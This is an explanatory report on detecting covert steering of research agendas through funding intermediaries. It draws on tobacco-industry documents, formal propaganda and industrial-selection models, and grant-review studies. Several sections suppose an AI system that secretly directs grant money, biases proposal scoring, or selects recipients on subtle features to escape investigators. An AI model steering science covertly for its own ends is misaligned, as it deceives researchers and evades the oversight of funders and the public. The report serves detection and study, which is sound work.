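# Detecting an AI system that steers scientific research agendas through funding intermediaries

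## How money sets a research agenda, and where an AI could enter

A research agenda is the set of questions a scientific field works on and the share of effort each one receives. Most agendas are unwritten and result from thousands of separate decisions about which projects to fund, so funders have some say in what a field learns. They usually exert this influence openly, but several companies and at least one government agency, the US Central Intelligence Agency, have passed money to researchers through foundations and institutes in ways that hid whose aims it served. An advanced AI system might do something similar, and these historical cases are the best available guide to whether anyone would find out.

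### How a question gets money

Funders award much of the money for research through competitions. A funder publishes a call for proposals, which sets out a budget, a deadline and usually some topics. Scientists write applications, other scientists review them, and a panel ranks them and recommends which to fund.

A small British funding call in the summer of 2026 followed these steps. CRANE, an academic network for cybersecurity research, receives money from the Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council, a public funder, and passes some of it on as grants. Its main call of the year, *Securing Trust, Autonomy, and Resilience in Future Cyber Ecosystems*, offered up to about £580,000 in awards of at most £50,000 each, enough for eleven projects at the maximum. The call opened in mid-June and closed on 31 July, with a panel due to meet in September. Winners would have up to nine months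 to do the work.

Much of the agenda had been set before anyone applied. CRANE had assessed technology trends and drawn the call's topics from that assessment: the integrity of AI systems, the security of autonomous machines, and decisions that people make with AI's help. It described these as examples and allowed other ideas, but a researcher whose subject had nothing to do with AI would have had reason to wait for a different call. The rules also excluded anything close to a finished product, and applicants were asked to tie speculative ideas to a practical need. The final mix of awards would depend on the balance of topics as well as on quality. None of these steps is sinister, but each moves effort from some questions to others.

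Funding decisions also affect later research and health guidelines. In the National Academies' *Sponsor Influences on the Quality and Independence of Health Research* (2023), Lisa Bero, who studies how sponsors affect science, describes research as a cycle in which questions lead to studies, studies lead to published results, and results prompt new questions. Other people gather the results into systematic reviews, which health authorities use to write guidelines. If nobody funds research on a question, health authorities have no studies of it to base guidelines on.

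Funding also shapes careers. *AI exposes what grant review really measures* (Trattner and LaRosa, 2026) discusses a 2018 study of Dutch research funding in which Thijs Bol, Mathijs de Vaan and Arnout van de Rijt compared early-career applicants just above and just below the cut-off for a grant. The two groups had nearly identical review scores, but over the following eight years the narrow winners received more than twice as much further funding as the narrow losers. Part of the gap arose because the losers applied less often afterwards, and the study did not find that research achievements from the first grant explained the winners' advantage. The study covers only one country, but if the pattern holds elsewhere, a funder who changes a few borderline decisions today has some influence over who is still in the field a decade from now.

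An agenda can also become lopsided without anyone wanting it to. Trattner and LaRosa imagine one researcher who wants to study how AI-driven news systems serve a small language but has no dataset or partner. Another proposes to study a popular English-language system and already has preliminary results. A panel can reasonably call the English project more feasible. If panels keep making that choice, the small language stays poorly studied because it was poorly studied before. Anyone who looks for hidden influence on science will find a lot of this kind of neglect, and most of it will be unintended.

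### Open agenda-setting and steering

All funders set research agendas, and they are entitled to. UKRI, the British national funder to which CRANE's research council belongs, reserves part of its budget for "strategic government and societal priorities". *U.S. pledges $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed scientific research* (Kovac, 2026) describes a much larger example, which the government announced even as overall federal research funding was set to decline in 2027. Lawmakers questioned the White House's senior science adviser about the cuts. In both cases, people who disagree with the priorities know who set them.

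Private funding can be just as open. According to *Cannabis companies and the sponsorship of scientific research*, two Canadian universities announced research chairs sponsored by cannabis companies in November 2018, a month after Canada legalised the drug. The topics included the medicinal potential of cannabinoids and the genetics of growing the plants in a cold climate. The companies' interest in these questions is obvious, so other scientists and the public can allow for it.

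Steering means changing a research agenda on purpose while concealing who is doing it or why. The principal is the party whose aims the money serves. A funding intermediary, or conduit, is a foundation, institute, trade body or fund that stands between the principal and the scientist. Intermediaries are an ordinary part of science. CRANE is one, and its website names the research council behind it. Funding through an intermediary becomes steering when someone conceals the principal's name or purpose. Five tobacco companies hid their purpose rather than their names when they paid an indoor air institute to study carpet fumes and office plants.

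There is no correct research agenda to compare the real one with. The philosopher Philip Kitcher, whose account of "well-ordered science" Trattner and LaRosa draw on, connects good priorities to informed deliberation among people who take one another's interests seriously. That standard covers how people should choose priorities, but it does not yield a list of topics. So a field that puts most of its effort into one question may have been steered there, or its members may just think the question is important.

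### Wrong answers and missing questions

Most research on sponsors concerns bias in results. Studies with industry money tend to reach conclusions that suit the sponsor, a pattern called the funding effect, and differences in the quality of their methods do not explain it. Bero gives the example of dairy products and heart disease, where industry-sponsored studies found a larger effect in dairy's favour, while the other studies taken together found almost none. Selective publication can produce this effect. Of 19 industry-sponsored trials of the drug gabapentin for nerve pain, seven were never published.

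A research agenda can be biased even if every published result is true. Bero notes that the gambling industry tends to fund research on the psychological and genetic traits of people who become addicted. These studies may be careful and correct, but a field made up largely of them will produce much more knowledge about gamblers than about the design of the games, and a policymaker who reads it will think about treatment. *Addressing social media platforms’ influence on academic research* says that industry can influence any stage of a study and often begins early, with the agenda.

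Researchers detect biased results by comparing studies of the same question under different sponsors, or by comparing a published paper with the plan its authors filed before they started. A biased agenda is much harder to show because the problem lies in studies that nobody did, not in a faulty paper. An investigator has to count the topics a field studies and argue that the mix would have been different without the money.

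### Evidence that sponsors shift agendas

The broadest evidence comes from a 2018 scoping review by Alice Fabbri and colleagues in the American Journal of Public Health. A scoping review maps the research on a subject without combining the results into a single estimate. Fabbri's team searched three databases, up to September 2017, for studies in any field of how industry sponsorship affects the choice of research questions, and found 36.

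Nineteen of these compared topics by sponsor and showed that industry favours lines of inquiry it can commercialise. Fabbri gives examples in the University of Sydney's *Why industry influence on research agendas must be addressed* (2018). Medical companies tend to fund research on drugs and devices. Food companies tend to fund research on single nutrients, which they can put in a product and advertise, more than research on whole diets. Another seven used internal documents from the tobacco, alcohol, sugar and mining industries. The documents describe how companies deliberately built research agendas that would support their policy positions and protect them from lawsuits, then spread them through conferences and committees. The remaining ten surveyed or interviewed researchers. Industry money was associated with a move towards applied work with commercial uses, and researchers' opinions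 on whether industry should have this role tended to depend on whether they accepted its money.

This is decent evidence that agendas follow corporate money, but it has serious limits. The 19 topic comparisons are snapshots, so they can't show whether a company changed what scientists do or picked scientists who were already doing it, a practice called industrial selection. They also depend on authors disclosing their funding. In nutrition, two-thirds of the trials with food industry funding tested nutrients rather than foods or diets. However, neither that analysis nor a similar one of long-term observational studies found a statistically significant difference in topics between funders, and poor disclosure of industry money hampered both.

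Interviews can miss outside influences on research agendas. Researchers may not notice these influences themselves, according to earlier work by Kleinman and Vallas cited in *Whose shoulders is health research standing on?* The paper also lists several authors who found no significant skew from commercial ties, but it objects that past studies looked only at direct links with companies and so could miss influence on academics without such links. That objection matters a great deal where money arrives through an intermediary. According to *The ‘snowball effect’*, which concerns early-career funding from the alcohol industry, there is also little research on how scientists decide whether to seek industry money.

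The review's main finding is also mostly about open behaviour. Bero, one of its authors, calls it self-evident that industries will fund research on their own products. A drug company that pays for drug trials under its own name is not steering anything. The evidence for concealed purposes comes from the seven document studies, which were possible only because particular companies' files had become available, often through litigation. Those studies can't show how many other companies did the same but kept their files private.

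### Three routes for an AI

As of early December 2026, nobody has publicly documented a case of an AI system steering research funding for its own ends. In the nearest case, an AI tool rejected half the proposals in the CRANE network's summer call before any human had read them, according to Times Higher Education's *AI-only research grant rejection in UKRI-funded call sparks alarm* (2026). Times Higher Education's *Grant proposals rejected by 'AI triage' to be reassessed* (2026) reports that academics objected and CRANE agreed to review all the applications again. The funder had used the tool to handle a large number of applications, but the episode shows that software can already determine which research questions reach a panel.

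An AI could affect an agenda by directing money, by assessing proposals, or by writing them. Directing money most resembles the corporate cases. The AI would be the principal, and its money would reach scientists through a foundation or institute. It would need to control funds or influence people who do, and it would need an organisation able to make grants. Such organisations have trustees, bank accounts and grant letters, so the scheme would leave many of the same records as a company's.

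On the assessment route, the AI needs no money because it works inside a funder that people run, advising on priorities or scoring applications. *Scoring Grant Applications with Large Language Models* (2026) describes how the Spanish funder La Caixa already uses language models to pick out proposals that are unlikely to succeed, with a quick human check against mistakes. UKRI plans to start more cautiously, with a trial that compares an AI's conclusions about past applications with the decisions people made. The European Research Council's *The use of AI in grant proposal evaluation* (2026) bars reviewers from asking an AI to judge a proposal's merit, even on their own computers. Advice on priorities could matter more than scores because it comes before anyone has applied.

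A biased AI scorer would be hard to detect from individual decisions because human reviewers disagree so much. *Scoring Grant Applications with Large Language Models* cites a correlation of only 0.2 between reviewers across 4,000 social science proposals, so a single odd rejection would not be evidence of bias. A mild preference for certain topics would show up only across many decisions.

An AI system could also enter through the writing of proposals. Many scientists now draft proposals with AI, and a system that suggests ideas to thousands of them could shift a field even if funders' behavior didn't change. Proposals written with AI help already tend to resemble work the agency has funded before, according to Northwestern University's *chatbots are changing who wins research grants study finds* (2026). Research on Research Institute's *Could agentic AI topple grant-funding systems?* warns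 that AI agents may also overwhelm funders with polished applications and leave them to make largely arbitrary choices.

An AI could bias an agenda through any of these routes, intentionally or not. The bias counts as steering only if it is intentional, meaning that the system picks its actions because of their effect on the agenda. This need not involve anything like human deliberation. In *AI's Capability in Assisting Scientific Research in Physics, Astrophysics, and Cosmology II* (2026), human reviewers gave proposals by people and by AI similar scores, while AI reviewers scored the AI-written ones about a point higher. The AI reviewers did not favour models from their own developer, which suggests a preference for a style of writing rather than for any developer's models. The Council of Canadian Academies (2022) warned of a feedback loop in which an AI predicts that certain fields will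 have high impact and researchers then crowd into them. Spelda and Stritecky (2026), in *How Artificial Intelligence Steers the Course of Science*, argue that even formal methods for matching models to scientists' requests cannot guarantee that AI will speed up science evenly or keep it diverse.

There is less evidence on intentional interference, and it comes from a related problem. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, tested whether models acting as research assistants inside an AI company would sabotage safety research. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) reports no confirmed instances of sabotage. This is mildly reassuring, but the models were helping with research that someone had already chosen and had no say in which research got funded.

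### Three questions for anyone looking

To detect steering by a company, an agency or an AI, investigators need to establish whether the research agenda shifted, whether a funder caused the shift, and who was behind the funder.

To see whether an agenda shifted, an investigator can compare topic share (the fraction of a field's papers or grants that address a given topic) with its level in earlier years or in a country where the suspected money did not go. Whether the agenda shifted is the easiest of the three questions to answer, but a shift proves little by itself, because topic shares also change when someone invents a new instrument or a disease breaks out.

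Showing that a funder caused the shift requires some idea of what would have happened without the money. The Dutch study can provide this by comparing applicants just above and just below a funding cut-off. These applicants are much alike, so a later difference between them probably comes from the grant. Most of the studies that Fabbri's team collected had no comparable design.

Publication counts can't identify a principal whom the publications don't mention, so finding out who stood behind the funder requires other evidence, such as letters, accounts, tax filings or a person willing to talk. If an AI had used the funding route, an investigator would probably first find people and organisations in the records, and would then have to establish that they were serving an AI's aims. On the assessment route, the funder's name would be genuine and there would be no hidden payer. The question would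 be whether the scores reflected the funder's priorities, the developer's or the system's own. The questions fit the writing route least well. An investigator could establish that the agenda had shifted, correctly find that no funder had caused it, and end the inquiry without examining the software the applicants used.

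## Formal models of funding that misleads without fraud

The studies that Fabbri's team reviewed could not show whether companies had changed what scientists do or had picked scientists who already suited them. A company could do either without anyone faking a result. Philosophers of science have built computer models of how far a funder could mislead people even if every scientist were honest. The models can't prove that any company did this, but they show what conditions each method needs to work, which helps an investigator decide what to look for.

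### Selective sharing

*How to Beat Science and Influence People* (Weatherall, O'Connor and Bruner, 2018) models two practices of the tobacco industry. In selective sharing, the industry publicised independent studies that favoured it. In biased production, it paid for new research, partly through its own grant committee, and published only the favourable results.

In the model, K scientists choose between two options, such as an old treatment and a new one. They know that option A succeeds half the time. Option B succeeds with probability 0.5 + ε, where ε is a small positive number, but the scientists know only that B's success rate is either ε higher or ε lower than A's. Each scientist starts with a random credence between 0 and 1, which is the probability they assign to B being better.

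The simulation runs in rounds. In each round, scientists with a credence above 0.5 try B n times and count the successes. The others use A, which yields no new information because everyone already knows its success rate. Scientists then share their results within their network and revise their credences by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence. A run ends when all the scientists use A or all have a credence above 0.99.

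Policymakers in the model also hold credences and update them by Bayes' rule, but they do no experiments. Each one listens to k of the K scientists. They begin as sceptics, with credences in B between 0 and 0.5. A propagandist wants policymakers to prefer A. The propagandist sees every scientist's results and passes on to the policymakers only the studies in which B succeeded less than half the time. The studies are all real, and the propagandist does nothing to influence the scientists.

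Under many settings of the model, a propagandist leads the policymakers to become almost certain of a falsehood while the scientists converge on the truth. Without the propagandist, the policymakers also reach the truth, only slightly later than the scientists.

### Ten trials or a hundred

The propagandist succeeds because honest studies of a small effect often point the wrong way. Suppose B succeeds 55% of the time. By the binomial formula, a scientist who tries it ten times has about a 26% chance of seeing fewer than five successes. With 100 trials, the chance of seeing fewer than 50 is about 13%. The table compares two fields that each run 1,000 trials of B in total.

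| | 100 studies of 10 trials | 10 studies of 100 trials |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that a study shows fewer than half successes | 26% | 13% |
| Expected number of such studies | 26 | 1.3 |
| Chance that there are none to share | almost zero | 24% |
| Average result in such studies | 3.5 successes in 10 | 47 successes in 100 |
| Excess of failures over successes, all such studies together | 79 | 8 |

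By Bayes' rule, each success in this example multiplies the odds that B is better by 11/9 (0.55 divided by 0.45), and each failure divides them by 11/9. The total change in the odds therefore depends only on the number of successes minus the number of failures, which is about 100 over the full 1,000 trials.

A policymaker who starts with a credence of 0.25 in B and hears directly from half the scientists sees about 50 more successes than failures. In the field with small studies, the propagandist then adds results with 79 more failures than successes, and the policymaker's credence falls to about 0.001. In the field with large studies, the propagandist can add results with only 8 more failures than successes, and the credence rises above 0.999. The scientists in both fields did the same amount of work and were equally honest. These figures are averages, and individual runs would vary.

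Larger studies usually make policymakers harder to mislead, but not always. A misleading large study is more persuasive than a misleading small one, and very small studies often end in a tie, which the propagandist can't use. At a success rate of 55%, only 20% of two-trial studies show fewer than half successes, and moving from two trials to ten makes these misleading results more common.

Policymakers also do better when the gap between the options is wide and when they listen to more scientists. In the field with small studies, a policymaker who heard from every scientist would end with a credence of about 0.96 despite the propagandist. Adding scientists to the field often doesn't help if policymakers still listen to the same number, because the extra studies give the propagandist more to choose from. Weatherall and colleagues describe a policymaker's average credence in the next round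 as the present one multiplied by a factor above 1 for the scientists and a factor below 1 for the propagandist. If the product of the two factors is below 1, a long scientific debate makes policymakers more wrong.

Biased production works similarly, except that the propagandist has to pay for the studies. A propagandist with money for 1,000 trials can mislead most by running 1,000 studies of one trial each and publishing the 450 or so failures. A single study of 1,000 trials would point the wrong way less than once in a thousand attempts. Under biased production, having more independent scientists always helps policymakers, which is not true under selective sharing, because the propagandist doesn't share any of the independent results. Selective sharing is often more effective as well as cheaper, particularly when the field is large and the problem is hard.

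Someone with no agenda can have a similar effect. In another version of the model, a journalist tries to be fair by reporting one study from each side in every round. Policymakers still move towards the truth, but much more slowly than if the journalist had reported every study. So a lopsided sample of the evidence doesn't by itself show that anyone meant to mislead policymakers.

A selective sharer doesn't need to fund anyone, so the research agenda stays as it was and grant records would contain no trace of the campaign. A company has to fund scientists to change what they do.

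### Funding people for their methods

*Experimentation by Industrial Selection* (Holman and Bruner, 2017) begins with the case of drugs that suppress irregular heartbeats, which doctors widely prescribed in the 1980s because they believed this would prevent heart attacks. In 1989 a large randomised trial showed that the drugs greatly increased the risk of death. By one estimate, they killed tens of thousands of people, and possibly hundreds of thousands.

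Cardiologists had disagreed about how to test these drugs. Bernard Lown of Harvard, who first proposed the idea behind them, had warned that they could threaten survival, and the researchers around him counted deaths, which takes years. Joel Morganroth and Robert Winkle measured whether the drugs suppressed irregular beats, which takes days or weeks. Drug companies funded Morganroth and Winkle, and arranged for Morganroth to chair a conference on how the US drug regulator should evaluate such treatments. Morganroth held the same views before and after the companies funded him. But when Winkle found that the drugs might have deadly side effects and began testing them more rigorously, the companies cancelled his contracts.

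Researchers who kept their industry-friendly views published a great deal, and later wrote textbooks and sat on the regulator's advisory panels. Their measure slowly became the default, even among scientists without industry money. Companies had changed the field by industrial selection, without interfering in anyone's work.

To test whether this could happen without corruption, Holman and Bruner changed the same kind of network model in three ways. First, scientists differ in output, each starting with between 50 and 100 trials a round. Second, they differ in method, so the same drug appears more successful in some scientists' trials than in others'. Third, each round there is a 2% chance that one of the 20 scientists leaves. The newcomer who fills the place copies the method of an existing scientist, chosen with probability equal to that scientist's share of the field's total output.

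The drug succeeds 45% of the time and withholding it succeeds 50% of the time, so the right conclusion is not to use it. The simulated company funds any scientist whose method overstates the drug's success rate by more than a threshold, T. With T at 0.03, it funds those whose methods put the rate above 48%. Each funded scientist can run F extra trials per round. The money never directly affects a scientist's beliefs or methods.

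Suppose all 20 scientists run 75 trials a round and the company pays for 100 more by each of two scientists who use its favoured method. The grants raise the share of newcomers these two train from about one in ten to about one in five. The method spreads because these newcomers copy it and then qualify for the company's money too.

In the simulations, even modest company funding significantly lowered the chance that the community settled on the better option, and more funding lowered it further. Differences in method did some harm even without company funding, because some scientists started with methods that pointed to the worse option. When all scientists used the same method, funding had no effect because the company had no one to favour.

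Adding a public funder can make the outcome worse. In one version, a public agency supports every scientist whose output exceeds a threshold, and the company's grants help the scientists it favours to qualify. The agency then unknowingly amplifies the company's choices. When the agency ignores industry-funded trials, public money improves the outcome.

The Dutch grant study by Bol, de Vaan and van de Rijt partly supports this model. Small early advantages grew, but the study did not trace the growth to research achievements, while the model depends on research output. Real funders may be responding to the earlier award itself, in which case industrial selection could work even if the funded scientists did little with the money.

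### Funding other questions

A company can also fund sound research on other causes of a harm to draw attention away from its own product, a practice called industrial distraction. O'Connor and Freeborn (2025) explain in *Industrial Distraction* how this could mislead a perfectly rational reader, using Coca-Cola's support for research on exercise and obesity as their main example.

Their reader starts out 60% confident that sugary drinks lead to obesity and 40% confident that inactivity does. On learning that obesity has risen, the reader becomes about 77% confident in the sugary-drink explanation and 52% confident in inactivity. Then good research establishes that inactivity is definitely a cause. Because inactivity now helps explain the rise, the reader's confidence in the sugary-drink explanation drops to about 63%. Statisticians call this "explaining away". The effect depends on the model's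 assumptions, including that the two causes are independent and that there are no others.

With these numbers, the reader ends up right about inactivity and slightly more suspicious of sugary drinks than at the beginning, so there is some force to the objection that the reader has simply learned something true. O'Connor and Freeborn answer that the company has chosen which truths people hear. Readers get a lot of information about inactivity and too little about drinks, which can lead even a rational person to a false overall picture.

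Distraction and selection often overlap, because the easiest way to get more research on a convenient cause is to fund people who already study it. In *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research*, Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues (2025) argue that technology companies have done both. Facebook argued in one study that users were more responsible than its algorithm for political polarisation. More recently, industry researchers have attributed some of the harm from social media to people's negative mindsets about it. Google, Facebook and Twitter all funded or assisted research on labels and "nudges" that discourage users from sharing bad content. This work all concerns what users do, so a regulator who read it would have little reason to consider how the companies design their products.

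Some of these studies can be accurate and still give the wrong impression. A study of Twitter's crowd-sourced fact-checks found that these notes reduced engagement with misleading posts. But it measured the effect only after a note had appeared, when most of the sharing was over. The benefit would have looked much smaller across the whole life of a post.

Companies can also shape the research agenda by controlling access to data, which an investigator who looked only at grants would miss. Bak-Coleman and colleagues point out that platforms have given outside researchers some information about what users post but very few tools for studying the algorithms. Independent scientists therefore study users disproportionately, whether or not they take industry money. Companies can also choose which researchers get access. For a large project on the 2020 US election, Meta worked with two academics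 who already had ties to the company. The academics could choose their own team, but only from researchers who had taken part in an earlier Meta data project, and Meta had to approve the experimental designs.

The technology examples are better evidence that funding diverted attention than that companies intended it to. Facebook put its own name on some of this research. The main evidence of intent is how well the topics suit the companies, but a company might also study users because it has excellent data on them and wants them to behave better. The work was steering only if someone concealed the company's role or purpose.

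### How far to trust the models

The modellers deliberately made the agents in these simulations ideally rational, unlike real people. Because the simulated scientists can't be corrupted, corruption can't explain any bias that the field develops. O'Connor and Freeborn add that real people may be easier to mislead, because they tend to believe claims they hear repeatedly. But the simplification also helps the propagandist, because the simulated policymakers never discount a source for reporting only bad news about B, as a real official might. Weatherall and colleagues accept that such discounting could be a defence, but note that some sensible-looking rules for it leave groups permanently divided.

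The modellers also choose the parameter values. Weatherall and colleagues tried 4 to 50 scientists and studies of 1 to 1,000 trials, and they say that computing time influenced some of these choices. Such choices can change a model's result. An early network model suggested that scientists do better when they communicate less, but Rosenstock, O'Connor and Bruner (2016) showed in *In Epistemic Networks, is Less Really More?* that this fails under other settings. They concluded that only robust results should inform advice to real communities. Two of the three also worked on the propaganda model, and that paper reports that its main trends held across the settings tried.

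A policymaker in the model can count the same study twice, once from the scientist and again from the propagandist. Weatherall and colleagues defend this assumption as a realistic effect of repetition, and they found similar but weaker results without it. In the worked example above, if the policymaker in the field with small studies ignored repeats, their credence in B would end at about 0.73 instead of 0.001.

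Neither the propaganda model nor the industrial selection model takes its parameter values from a real field. In an exchange with Dunja Šešelja in *Cognitive Science of Philosophy Symposium*, Hannah Rubin argues that an idealised model can still be useful as a counterexample. Many policies, such as conflict-of-interest statements and ethics training, assume that industry money biases science by corrupting researchers, and Holman and Bruner's model shows that it can bias science without corrupting anyone. Šešelja replies that even a robust result may depend on an unrealistic assumption that nobody has varied. She would treat a model as a source of hypotheses until someone has compared it with data. Such a comparison is feasible, since the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Agent-Based Modeling in the Philosophy of Science* cites a researcher who calibrated a different kind of model of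 science with publication data.

Weatherall and colleagues think their model is realistic enough to describe something that could happen, and they rely on historical evidence to show that the tobacco industry did it. *Industry Influencing Collective Scientific Reasoning* adds some support with a less simplified model. In it, scientists exchange arguments across a network, and industry can either filter its private research or direct scientists towards experiments that are unlikely to be informative. Industry influence remained a plausible threat even under optimistic assumptions.

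Rubin's argument seems right. The models show that sound studies can together produce a misleading field, but not how much money that would take in a particular field or how often it has happened.

### Looking at the pattern of awards

If every funded study is sound, checking the studies one at a time won't reveal any steering. The evidence is in which scientists the fund chose. An investigator would need a list of recipients, a record of each recipient's methods and topics before their first award, and a comparison group of similar scientists the fund did not support.

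Suppose 30% of the scientists in a field use a method that tends to favour a certain conclusion. A fund that ignored method would give them about 6 of its first 20 awards. If a fund gave them 14, luck would be a poor explanation, because chance would produce 14 or more only about once in 4,000 times. If it gave them 9, an investigator would learn little, because chance would produce 9 or more about 11% of the time. If it gave them the same share of 200 awards, or 90, chance would produce a result at least that high less than once in 100,000 times.

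Dates help to separate selection from pressure. Morganroth used much the same methods in 1978 and 1986, which suggests that companies chose him for his views. A change in recipients' methods soon after they were paid would suggest pressure instead. Cancelled contracts are also informative. Winkle lost his funding after his findings became inconvenient, which is hard to explain by an interest in good cardiology.

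Incomplete records limit all of this. Bak-Coleman and colleagues found that Meta's research blog lists more than a thousand people the company has funded, while a search of a large publication database found only 472 papers by independent academics that acknowledge its money. The figures count different things, people and papers, so they don't give a rate of non-disclosure, but a list of recipients compiled from acknowledgements would probably miss many names. Researchers have begun this kind of work anyway, and *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research* (2026) measures how selectively firms invest in particular scientists. Even a complete list of recipients could show only that a fund had a preference, and would not identify whose preference it was.

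### If an AI had read every record

Holman and Bruner write that industry "was able to survey the community" of heart researchers and identify the most useful methods. That was manageable in a field whose leading figures had made their positions public. An AI system that could read every scientist's publications, grant reports and conference talks could do the same in many fields at once, including some where nobody has yet noticed that the choice of method matters.

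It would also bring real funding closer to the model. The simulated company knows exactly how much each scientist's method biases results in the drug's favor, which no real company could know. An AI with good predictions might therefore need fewer awards to get the same effect, leaving an investigator fewer to count. It could also base its predictions on many small features of a scientist's work, so that recipients looked much like their colleagues on any single measure. But the awards and the recipients' earlier papers would still exist. Even after reading the record, the AI would not predict perfectly, because scientists change their minds. If it had picked someone like Winkle, it would have had to keep paying for unwelcome results or stop, and stopping would have left a trace.

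Investigators could use AI in the same way, having it read only what recipients had published before their first award, predict what each was likely to find, and compare the predictions with those for similar scientists who received no funding. This is fairly simple when the funder is a drug company, because investigators can ask about findings that bear on its product. An AI acting for itself may have no product and its goals may be unknown, so investigators may not know which findings to ask about.

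The pattern could also arise unintentionally. An AI that ranked applicants by how much they had published would amplify existing advantages, like the public agency in Holman and Bruner's model. Its list of awards might look the same as one produced by deliberate selection.

An investigator with no guess about the AI's aims would have to search for any unusual feature that recipients share. Testing a thousand features, each with a 1% risk of a false alarm, would produce about ten false alarms on average even if the fund were neutral. The usual protection is to look for patterns in half of the awards and then check them against the other half, which again requires a fund that has made many awards.

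## What internal documents revealed about tobacco and sugar

Investigators usually need internal letters, memos or minutes to find out whose preferences a fund's awards reflect. Researchers have used such documents to work out how the American tobacco and sugar industries influenced science in the second half of the twentieth century. Most of the tobacco documents became public through leaks and lawsuits, while the sugar documents sat in a university archive until someone searched for them.

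### The Council for Tobacco Research

In January 1954, soon after a prominent study linked smoking to cancer, seven cigarette companies and seven other tobacco businesses formed the body that became the Council for Tobacco Research. They announced it in hundreds of newspapers and said it would fund independent research on whether smoking caused lung cancer. According to *Activity of the Tobacco Industry in Research and Scientific Literature*, John Hill, the head of a public relations company, had persuaded the companies' chief executives that supporting science would serve them better than shunning it. In a 1954 memo, his firm wrote that the purpose of any activity at that stage should be "reassurance of the public".

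Cigarette companies funded the council in proportion to their market share, and it made grants to scientists at universities and hospitals rather than running its own laboratories. By 1994 it had given more than $243 million to 1,038 researchers, according to Science's *Tobacco Money Lights Up a Debate* (1996). Scientists applied in the usual way, and a scientific advisory board of well-known researchers rated their applications for merit and relevance.

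Between 1966 and 1990 the council also paid for "special projects", which the advisory board did not review. Harmon McAllister, the council's last scientific director, explained the system when he testified for the tobacco companies in a federal racketeering case in the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia. His testimony, *Joint Defendants' Direct Examination of Harmon McAllister, Ph.D*, includes a handwritten procedure from the council's files. Under this procedure, someone identified only as "X" would describe a project and its cost to the scientific director. If the director approved, X needed the agreement of the companies' general counsel, their most senior lawyers. The scientist applied for the money only after they agreed.

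The council's own list has about 120 special projects, which cost about $18 million, compared with $317 million for its grants and research contracts. *Science* reports 139 projects for the same sum. Bero's *Tobacco industry manipulation of research* quotes Ernest Pepples, general counsel of the cigarette maker Brown & Williamson, telling his chief executive in 1978 that the industry had designed some special projects to find scientists and doctors who might testify for it in lawsuits or before legislators.

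But according to minutes from December 1965, the scientific director told the advisory board that the scientific staff would decide whether to start special projects. The council's annual reports, which went to medical schools and libraries, left the special projects out.

Some of the scientists may not have known either. Theodor Sterling, an epidemiologist who questioned the statistics on smoking and lung cancer, received $5.8 million, more than anyone else in the programme. He told Science that until recently he had "no idea" that his work was a special project or that lawyers were involved. McAllister testified that the council's letters to these researchers always used the term "Special Project" and asked them to use it in their publications. If Sterling received such letters, they contradict his claim about the special project but not his claim about the lawyers, because nothing in the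 term indicated that company lawyers had approved the work. Some researchers printed the acknowledgement as requested, others changed the wording, and others did not mention the council.

### How the lawyers' role came out

The first big disclosure came from a smoker's lawsuit against the cigarette maker Liggett. When the plaintiff asked for papers on the special projects, the company claimed attorney-client privilege, which protects confidential communications between lawyers and their clients. Judge H. Lee Sarokin reviewed some of the 1,500 disputed documents and concluded in February 1992 that the companies had abused the privilege. He noted that the council's ordinary grants mostly avoided the central health questions about smoking, while the special projects dealt with them directly. The companies believed they could keep unwelcome results out of court by having lawyers handle this research.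 An appeals court set aside Sarokin's order later that year and removed him from the case, but the press had already reported his opinion widely.

Two years later, a paralegal who had worked for a law firm representing Brown & Williamson leaked copies of the company's papers. According to the University of California Press's *The Cigarette Papers*, a box of 4,000 pages from "Mr. Butts" reached Stanton Glantz, a professor at the University of California, San Francisco, in May 1994. The university put the papers in its library. According to Times Higher Education's *Stubbing out the truth*, the company's lawyers demanded them back, asked for the names of everyone who had read them, and sent private investigators to watch the archive. The university refused to return the papers and put them on the internet.

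In July 1995, Bero and colleagues published the fullest analysis of the lawyers' role, *Lawyer control of the tobacco industry's external research program*. They combined the leaked papers with documents from Congress and the private papers of a former officer of British American Tobacco, Brown & Williamson's parent company. The companies had told the public that they chose outside research through scientific review, but memos between their lawyers showed that merit had played little part in choosing these projects. The industry used the results for publicity, to draw attention away from tobacco, and to influence policymakers, sometimes secretly.

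Law firms also paid for some research directly, including work on genetic factors in lung disease and on the health effects of stress and low-protein diets. This is industrial distraction, and the documents provide evidence of motive, which the social media examples lack. A leaker and a congressional committee chose many of the documents, so the collection can't show how typical each practice was. But the lawyers were writing to one another about their own work and had little reason to make themselves look worse than they were.

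### Were the ordinary grants independent?

The council's defenders said critics were judging a large grant programme by a small one that the companies ran separately. Manfred Karnovsky, a Harvard biochemist who spent ten years on the advisory board, told Science that nobody had ever put undue pressure on the board. Peter Vogt, another member, thought the board compared well with any review panel at the National Institutes of Health, the main US funder of medical research. Many grantees had applied because they respected the scientists on the board. McAllister added that government reports on smoking had cited hundreds of papers by scientists with council grants. He had worked for the council for 21 years and was its paid consultant when he testified, but the board members' accounts broadly agree with his.

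The council did sometimes fund research that produced unwelcome findings. Gary Friedman, an epidemiologist, used its money for a study that found more heart disease in smokers than in non-smokers, and published the results in a leading medical journal in 1979. The council responded with a press release stating that his study did not suggest cause and effect. Friedman thought the release was inappropriate for a supposedly unbiased funder, but rejected Glantz's claim that the council had "trashed" him.

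The separation between the lawyers and the ordinary grants failed at least once. In 1978 the council's directors authorised its lawyers to check that the research it funded was within its legal powers, and for several years those lawyers reviewed some ordinary applications. According to McAllister, they also represented one or more of the cigarette companies.

A larger problem is that even an honest board can serve a sponsor's purpose, because it chooses only among the applications that the programme attracts. James Glenn, the council's president, told Congress in 1994 that no more than a tenth of its grants had anything to do with smoking or tobacco. McAllister replied that Glenn meant experiments with smoke and studies comparing smokers with non-smokers, and that basic research on cancer was relevant too. Reviewers treated it as relevant. In 1984 one of them, a government cancer scientist,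 gave Harold Varmus top marks for both merit and relevance for a proposal on genes involved in cancer. Varmus later won a Nobel Prize, and few people would call that a bad grant, but researchers can learn a great deal about cancer genes without learning much about cigarettes.

Craighead, a former board member, testified in the 1990s that he had resigned in 1977 because the council focused too much on the basic causes of disease and too little on tobacco. Internal papers weakened his accusation. McAllister produced Craighead's resignation letter, which mentioned only other commitments, and later letters in which Craighead expressed interest in rejoining.

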